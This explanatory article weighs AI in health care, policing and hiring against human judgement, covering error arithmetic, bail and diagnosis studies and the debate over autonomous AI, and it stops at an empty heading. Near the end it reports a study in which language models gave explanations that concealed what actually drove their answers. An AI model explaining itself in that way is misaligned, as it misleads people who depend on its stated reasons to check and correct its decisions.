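# Whether AI can be trusted in health care, public safety and decisions affecting diversity, and where human judgement is still needed

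## What AI decides in these fields, and how its errors are counted

Hospitals, police forces and employers use artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that has learned patterns from past records, to help decide whom to treat, stop and hire. Scientific American describes a case at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, where software flagged an elderly woman for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection). The protocol called for intravenous fluids, but her nurse saw from her dialysis catheter that they could harm her. In January 2026 British police wrongly arrested an Asian man, in a case that POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, links to face-search software. Derek Mobley, a US jobseeker, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through systems running on software from the company Workday and was rejected every time. CXM's *What the Workday Ruling Means for AI Hiring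 Discrimination* (2026) summarises his claim, which is now before a federal court.

People disagree about how far to trust AI systems and where human judgement is still needed. Much of the disagreement depends on which systems are in use, who makes the final decision, and what a phrase like "80% accurate" means for the person affected.

### The systems in use

Hospitals have used risk scores longer than any other kind of AI. A program reads a patient's record and estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis or readmission. According to ASTP (2025), the US government's health-technology office, 71% of US hospitals had such predictive AI built into their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Most of these hospitals checked at least some of their models for accuracy and bias, but fewer checked all or most of their models.

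AI image readers look for disease in scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices for sale by December 2025, 1,039 of them for radiology, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). These figures show little about how much the devices are used, because cost and institutional barriers often keep authorised devices out of the clinic.

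Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. They arrived later and have spread faster. Hospitals use them in "scribes" that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of hospitals that use the records system of Epic, a large US supplier, have adopted scribes. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals had generative AI (which includes LLMs) in their records system, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*.

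Doctors also pick up these tools on their own. In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81% of US physicians said they use AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023 (*AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*). TechTarget gives 72% for the same survey, and it puts the sample at 2,051 physicians, while Fierce Healthcare puts it at nearly 1,700. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it has roughly doubled on either figure. The most common uses are summarising research and writing up care. The survey counts a doctor who has a program draft a letter as a user, so the 81% figure is a poor guide to how often AI influences a diagnosis.

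The police tool in dispute is face search, software that finds a face in an image, turns its features into numbers, and scores how closely those numbers resemble the ones stored for known people. According to the Home Office guide *Police use of facial recognition*, every force in England and Wales uses it after crimes to compare a picture from, say, a doorbell camera with custody photographs. Police run around 25,000 searches a month over some 19 million images, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. *The rise of facial recognition policing*, by Liberty Investigates, the investigative unit of the rights group Liberty, reports nearly 20,000 searches in all of 2021, up from 3,360 in 2014.

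Live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, is newer and less widespread. POST reports that 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it as of March 2026, and that it scanned 4.6 million faces in 2024. The number of camera vans is due to rise from 10 to 50 after a Home Office announcement in January 2026, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. In August 2026 the UK's data protection regulator said that more and more forces were starting to use the technology without any experience of it in public places, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

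Decisions affecting diversity are those on hiring, promotion, admission or credit that shape which groups are included. In hiring, the typical tool is CV screening software, which grades applications, recommends some and may reject others. Surveys of AI use in hiring give very different figures. House (2026), in *The Real Impact of AI in HR*, reports that 27% of organisations use AI in recruiting, based on a survey of 1,908 personnel professionals by SHRM, their US association. In a 2026 survey by the CV company Resume Genius, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, nearly 80% of hiring managers said they use it.

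The surveys differ even more on whether a person looks at an application before the software rejects it. In the Resume Genius survey, 6% said that AI can advance or reject candidates with limited human review, and another 19% said that it screens some out under rules people have set. In the survey behind WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejects applicants before a human sees them. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the difference, because a manager who wrote the rule may feel that a person made the decision even if nobody opened the CV.

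SHRM's 27% looks like the safer estimate of the share of employers that use AI in recruiting, but it understates the share of applicants who encounter AI, because large employers receive more applications and are more likely to use it. Among very large organisations, 60% have adopted AI somewhere in personnel work, compared with about a third of small ones. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software over the period at issue, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). AI did not necessarily influence all of those rejections, because employers can leave the software's AI features switched off.

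### Four degrees of human involvement

The phrase "AI decides who is hired" can describe very different arrangements. A useful way to sort them is by what a person must do before the AI's output takes effect.

- AI advises. A person makes the decision and may ignore the software, an arrangement called decision support. Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, gives the example of German radiologists who could consult an AI system on a mammogram if they wished.
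- A person approves each case. The software proposes, and nothing happens until someone agrees. British police describe their searches of custody photographs in this way: a trained user and then an investigator must look at every suggested match, and the Home Office states that "No decisions are made by the algorithm".
- A person monitors and can intervene. The output takes effect unless someone stops it, so most cases go through unexamined. An employer whose software rejects applicants under preset rules, while a recruiter watches the totals and can reinstate people, works like this.
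- AI decides alone. The decision takes effect without a person reviewing that case, which makes it an autonomous decision. Health chatbots come close, since a patient may act on the answer with no professional present.

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve, or can change, an output before it takes effect. An override is a person's decision to depart from the AI's recommendation. It isn't always clear how to classify a new product. Utah had begun a pilot of AI-supported prescribing by January 2026, and whether it counts as advice or something stronger depends on whether a clinician must sign each prescription.

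An AI system may have a person review its alerts but no one review the cases it doesn't flag. When a live facial recognition camera in Britain finds a match, officers nearby decide what to do, but when it finds none, the system deletes the image and the person walks on. Similarly, when a sepsis system gives no alert, no one is called to check the patient.

The other is that these degrees describe the rules, and people's behaviour can differ from them. The rules allowed the Nevada nurse to question the alert, yet the charge nurse pressed him to follow the protocol after he raised the problem. Even without such pressure, people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it.

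### Counting the errors

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, of whom 70 have sepsis. The base rate, meaning the share of people examined who have the condition being looked for, is 7%. Suppose also that the alert has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis, and a specificity of 80%, meaning it leaves unflagged 80% of those who don't. The results look like this.

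| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 186 | 744 | 930 |
| Total | 242 | 758 | 1,000 |

A nurse who hears the alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. Here, 56 of the 242 alarms are right, or 23%. This share is called precision, though doctors call it positive predictive value. Although the system is 80% accurate overall, more than three in four of its alarms are false.

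The cause is arithmetic and has little to do with bad engineering. The healthy group is 13 times the size of the sick group, so a 20% error rate among the healthy produces far more alarms than an 80% success rate among the sick. In general:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

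If the same alert runs on a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it raises 8 true alarms and 198 false ones, and its precision falls to about 4%. On a ward where 300 in 1,000 have sepsis, the same software has a precision of 63%. A precision figure from one hospital therefore can't simply be applied to another with different patients.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The alert in the table is correct for 800 of the 1,000 patients. An alert that never went off would be correct for 930, even though it would miss every case of sepsis.

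Real alerts have had this problem. Albert Wu of Johns Hopkins University, co-author of a 2022 study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, told the AMA that most earlier systems of this type "guessed wrong much more often than they get it right". He was speaking in support of his own university's system, so the comparison is not neutral, but the worked example shows how easily it could be true. Stanford HAI reports that TREWS, now in 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals, identified 82% of sepsis cases. That figure is the system's sensitivity, which doesn't show how many false alarms staff had to answer.

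Even at a very low base rate, most of a system's alerts can be correct if its specificity is high enough. POST reports that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts from live face recognition in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were correct, a precision of 99.5%. The system raised false alerts for 0.0003% of faces, which implies that the cameras scanned somewhat over 3 million people. With the 80% specificity of the hospital example, it would have raised more than 600,000 false alerts.

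But sensitivity can't be calculated from those figures, because nobody knows how many wanted people passed the cameras unnoticed. Both kinds of error also depend on the threshold operators set, the similarity score below which the system ignores a match (0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 in some police systems). A higher threshold flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted ones.

Of the three fields, hiring is the one where errors are hardest to count. A patient whose sepsis the software missed usually gets sicker, and the staff find out, but an employer never learns how well a wrongly rejected applicant would have done the job. One can still compare rejection rates between groups, as the Workday plaintiffs want to do, but an employer's ordinary records don't show how many rejections were wrong.

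### Two senses of trust

Trusting a system can mean expecting it to be accurate, which the figures above help to assess. It can also mean being able to hold someone accountable when the system is wrong, which sensitivity figures don't address. Physicians want both. In the AMA survey, 88% called robust validation of safety and efficacy critical to wider adoption, and clear liability rules ranked first among the regulatory steps that would build their trust.

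A person can carry the risk of a bad outcome from an alert they neither chose nor believed, as the nurse in Nevada would have. Three-quarters of US hospitals told ASTP that several entities share responsibility for evaluating their predictive AI. This may mean the AI is checked thoroughly, or that no one in particular is accountable for a failure.

Mobley's lawsuit is largely a dispute about accountability. Workday argued that employers decide whether to use its AI features, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). But the court found it plausible that employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, so the company could count as their "agent" under discrimination law, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In June 2026 the judge let the central claims go forward. Lawyers at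 Duane Morris point out that this isn't a final ruling on the merits and that whether the software discriminated remains unproven.

There are four competing views on how to use AI in these decisions. Some hold that AI should decide wherever it is measurably more accurate than the people who decide now. Others want AI to assist but a person to make every final decision, in line with the AMA's demand for tools that "enhance—not replace" physicians. Critics of that arrangement say human review is too weak a safeguard, so protection must come from institutions such as regulators and courts, and from refusing some uses altogether. Others would leave to AI the cases it handles reliably and send the rest to people, much as a sepsis model described in Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) withholds a prediction when a patient is unlike any in its data.

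## The view that AI should decide where it is more accurate

Some people think a decision should go to whichever makes fewer mistakes, a person or a machine. If a program predicts disease, or whether a defendant will flee, better than the professional who now decides, then keeping the professional in charge causes extra errors that harm patients and defendants. The argument is much older than today's AI, and its first evidence came from formulas that a clerk could work out on paper.

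### Formulas against clinicians

The American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, a professional reads a file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, for example by adding points for each past conviction, and the weight given to each fact is based on records of how earlier cases turned out. Meehl collected about 20 studies in which both methods had predicted the same thing, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. In all but one, the rule was about as accurate as the professionals or more accurate.

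Grove, Zald and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 136 earlier comparisons of rules with clinicians in health and human behaviour. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, rules clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%, while the rest were close to ties. More experienced clinicians did no better against the rules, and clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

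The formula and the expert often performed about equally well, so "the formula beats the expert" is too strong a summary. But clinicians rarely did clearly better, and equal performance is still a reason to prefer the formula if it costs less to run.

Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. It gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts, whereas a doctor may judge the same file differently on Monday morning and Friday evening. Suppose a doctor's rules of thumb, applied consistently, would have a correlation of 0.50 with patients' outcomes (0 is no relation, 1 is perfect prediction), but the doctor's judgements on two readings of the same files correlate at only 0.64. This random variation multiplies the doctor's accuracy by the square root of 0.64, or 0.8, which lowers the correlation with outcomes to 0.40. A program that applied the doctor's rules without variation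 would keep the correlation at 0.50, which is why a model trained on experts' judgements can sometimes predict outcomes better than the experts do.

Meehl saw an exception. A formula might give a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. The Nevada nurse who noticed the dialysis catheter had similarly important information. Supporters of the formula accept the example, but they think professionals claim such exceptions far too often, so most of their departures from the formula make the prediction worse.

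### The bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the argument to courts in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under state law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so the researchers had a clear outcome to predict.

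They used about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013. Judges released just under 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model on some of the released defendants, using the current charge, the criminal record and age but not race. The model combined many small decision rules and was far simpler than an LLM. They then used it to estimate the risk for defendants who were not in its training data.

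Judges released many people whom the model rated as very high risk. They released nearly half of the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released later missed court.

The researchers then simulated jailing defendants in order of predicted risk, highest first, until the share jailed matched the judges' share. Crime fell by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, crime could be held at the judges' level with up to 41.9% fewer people jailed. "Crime" in these figures mostly means missed court dates, although the researchers also found reductions in rearrests, including for violent offences.

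These figures depend on what jailed defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. A label is the recorded outcome that a system is trained to predict, here whether the defendant came back to court. Jailed defendants have no label because they were not free to miss court. Economists and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which the people who made past decisions also determined which outcomes were recorded.

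A simulation can make a model look better than it is. A judge might jail a young man with a short record because he says in the courtroom that he is leaving town. The model has only the short record, so it compares him with young men whom judges released, most of whom came back to court, and rates him as safe. The simulation would then count the model as having correctly freed a harmless person, although the judge was right.

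The paper's best answer is to compare lenient judges with stricter ones, who see similar defendants because of how the court schedules cases. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and 15 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 and 12 miss court. The model then picks the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 6 of those 10 had missed court, the remaining 80 include 9 who missed court, 3 fewer than under the strict judge. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the lenient judge released all 90 and their outcomes are known. In the real data, the model chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did.

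This test can show that a model picks additional people to jail better than a strict judge does, but not what would happen if the model released people whom every judge would have jailed. Estimating that required assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. When the jailed defendants were assumed to be riskier, the gains shrank but didn't disappear. The 41.9% figure is therefore much less certain than the finding that judges rank defendants poorly, which is quite solid. No court in the study followed the model's rankings.

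### Language models against doctors

Someone had to pick out the relevant facts and enter them into Meehl's formulas. An LLM can read the whole case as text, so the comparison with human judgement now extends to diagnosis and treatment planning.

Three randomised trials gave doctors short written accounts of cases based on real patients. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) asked 50 doctors to diagnose up to six cases, with or without OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 doctors on management, meaning what to do next for the patient. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) returned to the diagnostic cases with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a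 colleague. The model gave its own opinion, compared it with the doctor's and listed the disagreements. All three trials also tested the model on the cases without a doctor.

| Trial | Model and period | Doctors without the LLM | Doctors with the LLM | LLM alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4, late 2023 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | GPT-4, Nov 2023 to Apr 2024 | 36% | 43% | 44% |
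| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | Custom GPT-4, Dec 2024 to Jan 2025 | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |

The percentages are shares of the available marks. The top row gives medians, and the other two give averages. In the last trial, doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first.

Supporters of autonomous AI find the 2024 result the most telling. The LLM scored 92% alone, while doctors using it scored 76%. The 2026 trial used the same cases and scoring but gave doctors a better-designed way of working with the LLM, and most of the gap disappeared. The remaining difference was small enough to be chance. A good part of the 2024 gap therefore probably arose because doctors with little experience of LLMs used a plain chat window badly. Even with the better design, though, doctors using the LLM didn't score higher than the LLM alone.

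The AI's second opinion was also less independent of the doctor's than it was meant to be. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Everett and colleagues suspect that the model anchored on what the doctor had written, even though they had told it to ignore that.

The management trial has a weakness that favours LLMs. Graders gave marks for good suggestions but took none away for bad ones, which rewards longer answers. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than doctors without it after statistical adjustment, but only 3.7 points higher after further adjustment for answer length. However, a separate check found little difference in how harmful the answers would have been.

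Some tests go beyond prepared cases and use real hospital records. Peter Brodeur of Harvard Medical School and colleagues published one in *Science* in April 2026, using o1-preview, a model from September 2024 that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Five of their six experiments used published cases or earlier studies. The sixth used the records of just under 80 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, according to Digital Health Insights' *AI vs. physicians* (2026). The researchers gave the model the information available at triage, at the end of the emergency visit, and after admission. At triage, the model named the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two-thirds of the patients, while two senior doctors working from the same records each did so for about half. The gap narrowed as more information became available.

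An advantage at triage is useful because that is when staff know least and have to act fastest. But the model read records written by nurses and doctors, who had already decided what to ask and what to note down. Brodeur said, "In no way are we advocating that AI is ready to replace physicians."

MIRA, an AI agent from a German-led team, questioned patients, chose tests and planned treatment inside a copy of a hospital records system, where it could choose from more than 85,000 possible orders, according to Nature Asia. The developers tested it on over 500 real emergency cases and published the results in *Nature* in June 2026. MIRA made the correct diagnosis in 87.8% of cases, against 78.1% for the doctors it was compared with. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that the comparison covered 311 cases.

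MIRA questioned another AI program that played the patients, answering from clinical notes of a history that a clinician had already taken. MIRA never had to question someone who was frightened, confused or in too much pain to talk. The Decoder adds that MIRA's underlying model was already out of date when the study appeared.

These results therefore all come from models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones would probably score higher on the same tests. That strengthens the claim that AI can reason well about a written case, but it does not show that a written case represents a real patient well.

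### The case against a human check

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?" by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, and Neal and Vinod Khosla. They argue that LLMs already match or beat doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030", as Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes them.

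Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic built around AI, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

Their more surprising claim is that once AI is better than doctors at a task, having a doctor check its work makes the results worse. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI teams in support. Most hospitals assume the opposite, that AI checked by a doctor must be safer than AI alone. They say the same thing happened in chess. For some years after computers beat the world champion, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but by 2017 the best programs no longer gained anything from a human partner. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published three months earlier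 in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, makes a similar point about medical reasoning tests.

Emanuel gave the reason in an interview for Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*: a doctor who corrects an AI that is right 99.9% of the time will mostly be changing correct answers. A little algebra shows when he is right. Let $a$ be the share of cases the AI gets right, $c$ the share of its errors that the reviewer puts right, and $w$ the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then

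$$\text{accuracy after review} = a(1 - w) + (1 - a)c$$

A reviewer who fixes half of an AI's errors and spoils one in 20 of its correct answers would raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, but lower it from 95% to about 93%. Such a reviewer stops helping once the AI's accuracy reaches about 91%. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, the figure Emanuel gives, review helps only if the doctor is more than 999 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

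On this view, a doctor who reviews the AI's decisions goes from useful to harmful as the AI improves, even if the doctor's skill stays the same, because the AI leaves fewer errors to find.

Under the same algebra, a reviewer who steps in only with a broken-leg fact, one the AI had no way of seeing, would spoil very few correct answers and could go on helping even an excellent system. The formula also counts every error equally, whereas a hospital might accept several needless changes of antibiotic to prevent one fatal dose. The argument does rule out the assumption that a human check is always an improvement.

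### How far the simulation objection goes

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), replied that several of the studies behind the JAMA article are simulations, not blinded experiments, and that some don't support its conclusion. Emanuel answered that the forecast concerns what AI will do four years from now. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reports both the objection and the answer in *IA autonoma in medicina*.

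Whyte is largely right on the facts, and the JAMA paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. Some of the comparisons were also unfair to the doctors. In one, an AI system from Microsoft reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as doctors on 56 difficult cases, but the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In another, OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for a group of doctors who saw only 302 of them. In a third, physician judges preferred Google's AMIE to doctors at drawing out the patient's complaint, by 97% to 50%, but the patients were actors.

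Tests that use actors or written cases leave out the step where a sick person has to explain what is wrong. Whyte pointed to a February 2026 study in which most people failed to get good medical advice from chatbots. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in a post hosted by Wachter (2026), *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, that the participants were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and that one of them turned "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a "bad headache". That is a fair criticism of the study, but it doesn't show that real patients would do well.

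They also cite a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real online urgent-care visits, in which an AI system interviewed the patients. Reviewers rated its treatment recommendations above those of the doctors, who could see the AI's recommendations. This is direct but narrow evidence against the idea that AI does better only when it is given prepared facts. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the complaints were simple, mainly respiratory and urinary, that the AI declined to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, and that the reviewers, who were doctors, knew which recommendations were the AI's.

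The objection doesn't apply to the older evidence, because Meehl and Grove compared predictions with what later happened to people, whereas most of the LLM trials compare answers with a marking scheme that other doctors wrote. It also doesn't apply to a 2023 trial that the JAMA paper cites, in which people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 under ordinary care. Adjusting insulin is a repetitive task with a measurable result, much like the predictions on which formulas did well decades ago.

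The AMA wants AI to assist doctors, but much of the evidence that LLMs help doctors comes from the same kind of simulation. Anyone who discounts the LLM's score of 87% on its own in the Everett trial also has to discount the rise from 75% to 85% among the doctors who used it. Simulations are weak evidence about autonomous AI, but their weakness doesn't show that a doctor's approval improves the result.

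Sumant Ranji raises a more damaging objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, arguing that even in a real clinic, better performance on a measurable step such as diagnosis doesn't guarantee healthier patients. He cites a trial in Kenya where AI improved the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans without reducing treatment failure. His argument implies that trials still need to compare AI alone with doctors and follow the patients, and that testing better models on more written cases can't replace such trials.

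Emanuel agrees that such trials are needed and says the lack of rules on liability, regulation and payment is holding them back. Hospitals could start by running an AI silently alongside their doctors and comparing its diagnoses with what later tests show. That would be cheap and safe, but it would have the same problem as the bail study. When the AI and the doctor want different treatments, the patient gets the doctor's, and nobody finds out what the AI's would have done. Researchers could learn that only by giving some patients the treatment the AI chose.

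## The view that a person should make the final decision

If hospitals ran those trials and the AI's patients did better on average, many people would still want a person to make the final decision, because only some of their reasons depend on who is more accurate. They argue that a person may know facts the system lacks, that choosing a treatment or a sentence means weighing values as well as predicting outcomes, that people deserve reasons and a hearing, that someone must be accountable for the result, and that a person can notice when a case is unlike the training cases. These arguments have different weaknesses, and some support something weaker than having a person decide every case.

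### The case as doctors put it

The American Medical Association's framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026), lists five lasting responsibilities of doctors: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in practice, overseeing the use of technology, and advancing the profession. Under clinical judgement, doctors remain responsible for balancing competing risks and making decisions that fit each patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals".

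The framework does not require a doctor to approve every decision, so a hospital could follow it and still leave some decisions to software. The AMA expects software to take over some tasks and wants doctors to help define "where human oversight remains essential". John Whyte was stricter, telling Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop". The AMA represents doctors, whose work is at stake, so its position should be read with the same caution as the JAMA article.

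Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School made a narrower case in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases, and both worked on the 2024 GPT-4 diagnosis trial. They argue that after the diagnosis, when someone has to choose tests, treatment and follow-up, the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which they define as "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows", according to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

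### Facts the system lacks

The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* describes an employer's software that analyzes timecards and reports that a worker is chronically absent. A manager checks her file and finds that she is on legally protected leave. This example has the same structure as the case of the Nevada nurse and the dialysis catheter.

The obvious reply is to give the software the missing fact by connecting the employer's leave records to the timecard system. That removes the mistake for every worker, including those whose manager would have been too busy to open the file. An LLM can also ask for missing information. Medical Economics reports that physician judges in the AMIE study with actors preferred the AI at taking a medical history, by 85% to 50%, and at checking symptoms across the body, by 88% to 35%.

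That reply works for facts that somebody thought to record, or that a patient can put into words. There will always be other facts that nobody thought to collect, such as a daughter's remark that her mother "isn't herself today", and the reply works less well for those.

Even when a person knows a fact the software lacks, they don't necessarily need the final say. A nurse could type in "dialysis patient" and let the software recommend again. An older risk score accepts only a fixed set of entries, so a nurse with other information can use it only by overriding the score. An LLM accepts any sentence, though someone would have to test whether it gives that sentence the right weight. Missing facts are therefore a strong reason to give a person the final say over many systems now in hospitals, but that reason will probably weaken as software accepts more kinds of information.

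### One diagnosis and two right decisions

In an essay republished by NDTV, Parsons describes two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomás, who have the same slow-growing tumour confined to the prostate. Each can have surgery or radiation now, at the risk of incontinence and changes to sexual function, or have regular tests and biopsies and treat the cancer only if it grows. In a study that followed men with early prostate cancer for 15 years, fewer than 3 in 100 died of it with either approach, but the cancer spread about twice as often in the men who chose monitoring. Marcus can't live with an untreated cancer and chooses treatment. Tomás once watched a friend come out of radiation diminished, and monitoring is a relief to him.

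Parsons also gives Tomás advanced heart failure, which confuses the example. Heart failure makes him more likely to die of something else first, and any program with access to his record could allow for that. The two men need identical records for the example to isolate the part that values play.

So suppose that Tomás's heart is healthy, and (the numbers are invented) that among 100 men like these the cancer would spread in 10 under monitoring and in 5 after treatment, while treatment would leave 30 with lasting side effects they would otherwise have avoided. Treating all 100 prevents 5 cases of spread and causes 30 cases of side effects. Treatment is the better choice for a man if, by his own lights,

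$$5 \times \text{harm of spread} > 30 \times \text{harm of side effects}$$

which means that he considers spread more than six times as bad as the side effects. If Marcus considers it ten times as bad and Tomás three times, then treatment is right for Marcus and monitoring is right for Tomás. A better model would improve the estimates of 5 and 30. It could at most guess at the ten and the three, and Tomás would be entitled to say that the guess was wrong.

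But the example shows that Tomás should decide, not that his doctor should, because the values that matter are his. A program could ask him how he weighs the two harms, and doctors often guess patients' priorities badly. *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites research in which doctors believed that 71% of women with breast cancer would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, while only 7% of patients did.

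Parsons answers that patients work out what they want by talking with a doctor who knows them and returns to the question as circumstances change. This is plausible when the doctor has treated the patient for years, but less so when the patient is meeting a specialist for the first time.

Sentencing differs from medicine because a defendant can't choose his own sentence. A judge has to weigh punishment, deterrence, public safety and the chance of reform on the public's behalf. A legislature could fix those weights in advance and let software apply them, much as New York's bail law limited judges to a single consideration. If the law leaves the weights open, whoever configures the software would choose them for thousands of defendants at once, and few people would know they had done so. A judge chooses them in open court, one case at a time, and a higher court can review the decision. The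 need to weigh values is therefore a stronger reason to keep a human decision-maker in sentencing than in medicine, where patients can apply their own values.

### Reasons and a hearing

A worker who loses her job can reasonably ask why, and ask for a chance to respond. An explanation can help her correct a mistake, for example if the software counted her protected leave as absences. Many people also think that an employer who fires a worker without listening to her has wronged her, even if the decision was correct.

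One difficulty is that people often give reasons that did not influence their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the one on the far right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. A recruiter who rejects a candidate for "poor fit" may likewise be sincere but wrong about the cause. The reasons are clearer with a simple points formula of the kind Meehl studied, because anyone can see which facts counted and by how much.

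An LLM's explanation of its answer may not be trustworthy, because it can leave out what influenced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, both since replaced, by giving them example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

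The reasons given for a decision can still protect people even when they aren't what led to it. If a judge writes that she jailed a man because he had missed two court dates, his lawyer can check the dates and an appeal court can check whether the law allows that ground. The decision has to pass both checks, whatever her real motive was. Software could produce reasons for people to check in the same way.

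A hearing also requires a listener with the authority to change the outcome. But the hearing could come after an automated decision, as an appeal to a person. This argument therefore supports a right of appeal more clearly than it supports human review of every case. However, appeals help only people who know that software made the decision and have the time to challenge it.

### Answering for the result

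Parsons and Rodman's main argument is about accountability. They say that doctors often have good reason to depart from the textbook answer, and that "someone must answer for that deviation". They also think accountability changes the decision itself, because a clinician who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". In their account, the clinician has to reason about the decision and have a stake in its outcome, so signing whatever appears on the screen wouldn't be enough.

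However, the law can hold someone responsible without a person approving each case. Nobody approves each journey of a lift, yet its owner or maker can be liable if it falls. According to CalMatters, California already stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A hospital can also pay compensation that few nurses could afford. Having something to lose doesn't always improve a doctor's decisions, since fear of a lawsuit can lead to tests that mainly protect the doctor.

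A named doctor can explain to a family why this patient received this treatment, which compensation can't do, provided she made the decision herself and was free to make a different one. A California bill, AB 2575, would have protected that freedom. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, it would have let staff who provide direct care override decision support, and barred hospitals from punishing them for it even if the patient came to harm. It would also have stopped developers and hospitals from escaping liability by blaming a worker for not overriding the decision support. Critics say that without such protection, the human reviewer may serve mainly to take the blame. The hospital association opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

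### Cases unlike the training data

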